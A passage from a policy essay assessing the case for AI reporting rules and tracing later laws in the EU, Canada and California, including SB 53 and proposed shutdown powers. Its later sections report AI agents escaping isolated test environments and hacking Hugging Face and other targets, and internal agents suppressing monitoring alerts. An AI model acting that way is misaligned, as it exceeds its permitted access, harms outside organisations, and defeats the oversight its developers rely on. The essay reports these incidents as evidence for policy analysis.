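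The essay is less accurate about Canada. It says the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed in a House of Commons committee, but the committee never rejected the bill. It had been reviewing the bill clause by clause, according to Gowling WLG. The parliamentary session ended on 6 January 2025, five weeks before the essay appeared, and all unfinished bills lapsed, as DLA Piper's *Canadian privacy and AI horizon shifts again* (2025) explained. The revised scorecard rightly gives Canada no credit for the bill, though the conference version seems to give it some.

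Canada may not try again soon. A lawyer quoted in Canadian Lawyer's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* would be surprised to see another comprehensive AI bill. But the government introduced a narrower bill in June 2026 that would impose a duty to act responsibly on the companies behind AI chatbots (Ridder, 2026, *AI safety advocates say bill a good 'first step' on regulation*).

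The EU has moved furthest since the scorecard. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Office has been able to demand information about general-purpose models, obtain access to evaluate them and order corrective measures. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). New labeling duties began the same day, though providers of older systems had until 2 December to comply with the rule on marking AI-generated content, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

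At the same time, the EU delayed other parts of the law through an amending regulation, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The regulation postponed the rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*. The National Law Review notes that the transparency and reporting duties for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. This looks roughly like the order the essay recommends, with reporting first and heavier rules later, though the postponed rules also include many documentation duties.

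Elsewhere, South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and China added detailed labeling rules in September 2025. Casper and colleagues thought Britain might have a draft law within months, but the government's legislative program of May 2026 contained no AI bill (Jones 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*). The program did include a bill on "sandboxes", in which companies can test new products under temporarily relaxed rules (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*). Sandboxes may also produce evidence, but only about companies that choose to take part.

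### Costs beyond paperwork

The claim that process rules have little downside rests mainly on one example, a requirement to register any system whose development exceeds a set cost or amount of computation. Casper and colleagues accept that cost and computation can both be poor proxies for risk, and they would want a careful cost-benefit analysis before a government used either to restrict what a model may do. But they call the risk of needless paperwork from registration "practically negligible" beside the dangers of AI. They add that there may be no better proxy until public agencies can evaluate AI systems well.

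A threshold can also miss a dangerous model, a problem Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047. This affects registration as well as restrictions, because an incomplete register may falsely reassure officials. It is still better than no register if they remember what it leaves out. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". It recommends that policymakers be ready to change the metric as well as its value, and mentions the number of users as an alternative to computation.

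Casper and colleagues respond to the complaint that the 15 objectives would overburden developers by arguing that process rules are usually far lighter than substantive ones. They say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had already publicly committed to the most demanding practices, such as risk assessments and staged deployments. Staged deployment, which means releasing a system step by step, is not among the 15 objectives and would restrict developers more than most of them.

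The reply is convincing when a company already does the work, since handing over an existing risk assessment takes little effort and outsiders may learn a lot from it. It is weaker for work a company would not otherwise do, such as commissioning an outside assessment.

The claim of a negligible downside is also in tension with the 7D effect. If the effect works, developers will run more tests, delay some releases and perhaps abandon some products. Those changes may well be worthwhile, but they burden developers with more than paperwork. If developers change nothing, the rules impose little burden, but then only the information they produce can justify them.

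How much information they produce depends on how well AI can be tested. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation, so an auditor may miss a danger or report one that isn't there. In the earlier illustration, suppose the reports catch every real danger but also raise a false alarm in a tenth of the cases where there is no danger. If the government responds to each alarm with a ban, the unnecessary bans reduce the average gain by 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95, from 3.5 to 2.55. The rule is still worthwhile, but mistaken reports now do some harm. Requiring assessors to disclose their methods and what access they had helps, because other experts can then judge how reliable a finding is.

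Too many reports can be a problem as well. If a law punishes companies for failing to report an incident but not for reporting a trivial one, they will report everything. A small agency may then overlook a serious incident, and employees may treat the forms as routine. A good definition of "incident" would reduce this problem, but it is hard to write one that covers harms nobody has seen yet.

The First Amendment's protection of free speech limits what US governments can make companies say. In 2024, a federal appeals court found in *NetChoice v. Bonta* that a California law probably violated the amendment by requiring online businesses to assess and report the risk of exposing children to harmful material. Weeks later, in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, the court reached a similar conclusion about a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

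Neither case concerned AI developers, and American courts are more tolerant of laws that require companies to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts, such as those on a nutrition label. A rule requiring a company to report how much computation it uses would therefore probably be easier to defend than one requiring its opinion on the risks its models pose to society. This could weaken the essay's plan, because the opinion may be more informative.

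Another objection is that reporting rules start a slippery slope toward overregulation. Casper and colleagues concede that regulation and liability sometimes expand and harm industry. But they answer that if process rules lead to substantive ones, it will be because policymakers found the reported information persuasive. They argue that objecting to this amounts to saying that a democratic society needs protection from its own access to information.

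This is a good answer if the information is balanced, but most of the 15 objectives collect evidence of danger. Incident reports record what went wrong, and risk assessments look for what might. Few would show how many people a system helped, or what they would lose if a government restricted it. The essay says policymakers now have a skewed picture, and relying on these reports could skew it toward harm instead. Companies have a strong incentive to publicize the benefits, which partly corrects for this. The duty to report on a system's uses and effects after release could help further if regulators asked about benefits as well as harms.

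## Reception and the record of California's law

Bommasani and colleagues, whose 2024 article was the essay's main target, answered it mostly by moving toward it. Their July 2025 follow-up in *Science* cites the essay in support of the statement that evidence-based policy has sometimes promoted "negative societal outcomes". In the same sentence they concede that people have used the approach to justify inaction, though for this they cite a different paper. They give tobacco and fossil fuels as examples, and argue that policy should speed up the production of evidence as well as rest on it. They recommend that policymakers:

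- give developers incentives to test models before release, and have outside testers explain how much time and access they had and who paid them;
- require major companies to disclose more about their safety practices, to governments and especially to the public;
- monitor harms after release, learning from the database of cyber incidents that a US federal agency runs;
- protect outside researchers who test AI systems in good faith from legal liability;
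- strengthen defenses that help whether or not AI is involved, for example among companies that sell biological materials;
- help scientists reach a consensus on disputed questions, such as what would count as evidence that models help people build biological weapons.

Bommasani and colleagues still put marginal risk at the center, whereas the reporting duties Casper and colleagues propose would apply before anyone had measured it. Bommasani's group wants governments to encourage testing before release, while Casper's would require it. But both groups now want mandatory disclosure, and they have moved closer on thresholds. In *Science*, Bommasani and colleagues warn only against "absolute reliance" on computation or cost and ask for a set process for updating the criteria. The kind of rough threshold Casper and colleagues would accept could meet that standard.

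The citation doesn't prove that the essay changed anyone's mind. Bommasani and colleagues had already asked for transparency rules and incident reports in 2024, and may have reached their new position on their own.

Eight of the *Science* article's twenty authors also worked on *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which came out a month earlier. The report recommends "evidence-generating policy" because current evidence is so limited. It also counts modeling, simulations, adversarial testing and historical cases as evidence alongside observed harms, whereas evidence-based policy in medicine has often meant relying on randomized trials. A legislator who accepts this broader definition can act on a well-supported forecast before harm has been demonstrated.

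The essay has attracted little direct rebuttal. Most objections to early AI regulation resemble Casado's and address early regulation in general, not the essay's claim that a reporting duty needs less evidence than a ban.

### If-then commitments

Under an if-then commitment, a developer must have specified safeguards in place if its model shows a given capability. The safeguards are chosen before anyone knows whether the danger is real. The newsletter Transformer pointed out in 2024 that the blueprint in Bommasani and colleagues' first article closely resembled this idea, which Holden Karnofsky, Paul Christiano, the evaluation group METR and the British government had developed. Karnofsky's example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The developer could release it only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and the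 developer would have to store it so that terrorists were very unlikely to steal it.

No restriction applies until a test reveals the capability, so people who think no test ever will should expect little burden from the rule. The *Science* article endorses the approach and notes that governments already use it in fiscal, climate and disaster policy.

People who like the idea disagree about enforcement. Some would leave the commitments voluntary, some would require companies to write and follow their own, as SB 1047 would have done, and others would have governments write them. Transformer favored the second option, because competition gives companies a reason to break voluntary promises and nobody yet knew enough about dangerous capabilities to put specific tests into law. If legislators waited until a model had those capabilities before starting on a bill, passing it might take another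 two years.

Transformer also suggested asking sceptics what evidence would persuade them to act, to distinguish those who are sincere from those who are stalling. This test is fairer than the comparison with tobacco, because a sincere sceptic can pass it.

An if-then rule depends on someone running the tests and reporting the results to the government, so it complements the reporting duties the essay proposes but can't replace them. Whoever writes the rule must also choose the right trigger in advance.

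### What SB 53 requires

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* says the hope is that the law will build the "information infrastructure" that later AI policy will need, which is similar to the essay's aim.

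The bill sets no particular standards for these disclosures, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Developers must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and less if there is an imminent risk of death or injury. According to the online explainer *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*, they must also send the office summaries of any catastrophic risk from models they use internally, every three months by default.

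SB 53 covers about half of the essay's 15 objectives, most of them only in part. The law's frameworks and transparency reports resemble the duties the essay proposes to assess and report risks, but they concentrate on catastrophes and leave out most of the wider social risks Casper and colleagues had in mind. The law creates no register of frontier systems and no institute to study them. It doesn't require developers to document their computing resources or say whether they could shut a model down, and it has no provision for comparing developers' documents in court.

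The biggest gap is outside assessment. Legislators added compulsory third-party audits to the bill in July 2025 but removed them before passing it, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Developers now only have to disclose whether they used outside evaluators. The final version also dropped the attorney general's power to make rules under the law, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to technology industry lobbying. Late amendments also narrowed the whistleblower provisions, so the main protections cover only employees whose work involves the risk of critical safety incidents.

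The public sees little of what companies report about incidents. The reports are exempt from California's Public Records Act, although officials may share them with the legislature, the governor and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025)). The Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymized summary each year, but the first isn't due until 2027. Confidentiality may encourage frank reports, as it does in aviation, but it also removes much of the public pressure that the 7D effect depends on.

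New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident but has no whistleblower protection. It also lost its audit requirement after what CSIS calls fierce opposition. Illinois's SB 315 requires outside audits. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard, which would make the three state laws a de facto national standard.

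Assessments of the law's first year have been mostly favorable. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favors free markets, published John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* in October 2026. Bailey calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. Casper and colleagues give much the same reason for starting with process regulation.

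The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (November 2026) presents SB 53 as a way to ease the evidence dilemma. Companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies check the companies' claims. The study calls the law "a critical first step", but adds that California needs a stronger system of outside evaluation and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report, so the assessment comes partly from the approach's own designers. The study discloses that another of its writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, has since joined Anthropic.

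### The hacks the law missed

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI had escaped from a supposedly isolated test environment and hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days. According to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, the state said that the Hugging Face hack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. The law recognizes four kinds of critical safety incident:

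1. someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury;
2. a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
3. a developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. outside a test designed to elicit such behavior, a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

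Nobody was reported hurt in the Hugging Face hack, and the damage was far less than a billion dollars. The law's clause on deception comes closest to covering the hack, but a model can break out of a test environment without deceiving its developer, and the clause also requires a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The law's definition mostly covers disasters that have already happened, so it excludes many of the near misses that would warn of one.

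Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53, thinks Newsom was wrong to veto the first and settle for the second. He has a point about incident reports, because SB 1047 would have required them when a model acted autonomously without a user's request and this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been injured. But officials could still have argued over whether a hack of one company increased that risk.

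In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that the company wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Its proposed definition of these incidents is narrow, covering conduct that could get past another organization's security controls and compromise that organization's confidential information. This would cover a repeat of the Hugging Face hack, but it might miss a model that sabotaged its own developer's monitoring. OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts.

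On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and its safety promises deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. OpenAI replied that every major AI lab has identified the same problem, and that it has published detailed technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the hack.

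Bonta also alleges that OpenAI has withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company". Johnson (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* that, according to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If that is true, the state had a transparency law and the power to issue subpoenas, and still could not find out what had happened inside the company. This supports the essay's claim that developers hold the important evidence, but also suggests that a duty to report achieves little unless officials can check the reports.

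The lawsuit is also an awkward test of the 7D effect. Bonta uses OpenAI's own disclosures against it, including the one about monitoring alerts and a research report on how more capable models become harder to supervise. Other companies may decide to fix such problems early, as Casper and colleagues would hope, but they may also decide to publish less.

### From reporting to shutdown orders

Newsom responded to the incidents before Bonta sued. In September he signed SB 813, which sets up a framework to certify independent organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. On 18 September he issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). His reasons included AI agents that had defeated companies' security and apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI. He told state agencies to implement both laws faster, and asked a panel of experts to recommend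 changes to the state's safety laws, including ways to shut down a dangerous model. Kuang (2026) noted in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that this revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

The panel had four members, including Alondra Nelson, a co-author of the *Science* article. The state released the resulting recommendations on 18 November. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) sets them out in detail, and the main changes to SB 53 would be these:

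| Subject | SB 53 | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Developers write their own frameworks | The state sets a baseline |
| Critical incidents | Report within 15 days | Report within 48 hours |
| Outside testing | Disclose whether it took place | Compulsory, by licensed auditors |
| Whistleblowers | Mainly employees who work on safety risks | Also contractors and former employees |
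| Shutdown | No requirement | Developers prove they can do it, and the state can order it |
| AI that designs AI | No specific limit | Disclose the computation used, with possible state limits |

Several of these would fill gaps that the essay's list exposes in areas such as outside assessment and shutdown procedures. Others go much further and would let the state shut down a model or limit how companies use AI to build AI. Those powers are substantive regulation, and the essay's list contains nothing like them.

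The recommendations also address a weakness in outside assessment. Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies so that the companies keep working with them. The state may therefore assign auditors instead of letting companies hire them. The essay proposes that assessors disclose their methods and access, but disclosure alone wouldn't remove this pressure.

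None of this is law yet, but the mood has changed fast. CSIS, whose analysis ends in June 2026, found that the "kill switch" had lost support and that none of the newer state bills included one. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra, who takes office in January, has now promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### Federal preemption

Congress could override state AI laws before California strengthens its own. In 2025 it considered but dropped a ten-year moratorium on state AI legislation. That December President Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a national framework that would displace them.

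In June Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft bill that would stop states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", while requiring large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks (Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*). A safety group said the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In September Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would also override state laws, but impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026).

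Neither draft had become law when Newsom presented his recommendations in November. He urged Congress to adopt California's framework or use it as "a floor, not a ceiling" (Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026)).

For the essay's purposes, what a law requires matters more than whether it is state or federal. The House draft would keep a duty to disclose catastrophic risks, so some evidence would still arrive. But a three-year bar would stop states from trying broader definitions of an incident, just after California learned that its own was too narrow.

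### Did the law's evidence lead to stricter rules?

California began with reporting duties, and less than a year after they took effect its governor was recommending compulsory audits and shutdown orders. This looks like the escalation that opponents of process regulation feared. Casper and colleagues would answer that the reported information had persuaded officials.

But the evidence that persuaded officials doesn't seem to have come from SB 53. The state's announcement, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), cites dozens of incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses elsewhere. Companies made the best-known incidents public, though SB 53 didn't require them to. They may not have done so purely out of goodwill, since the victim of a hack can go public first. Confidential reports under SB 53 may also have influenced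 officials, but the hacks are enough to explain the officials' actions.

This doesn't give much support to the slippery slope objection either. The shutdown idea is older than SB 53, and the hacks would probably have revived it even without a reporting law in California.

The essay can't fairly be blamed for everything SB 53 missed, because legislators left out or narrowed the provisions most likely to have helped. Casper and colleagues wanted substantial incidents reported promptly, whether or not anyone was hurt, and frontier systems assessed independently. Even with those provisions, officials might have learned of the Hugging Face hack only slightly before OpenAI announced it. The provisions would be more useful for incidents that companies never announce, and Bonta alleges in his lawsuit that OpenAI still hasn't disclosed some. The Office of Emergency Services' first annual summary could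 give some idea of how many unannounced incidents there are, but only if companies reported them under SB 53's definition, which did not cover the Hugging Face hack.
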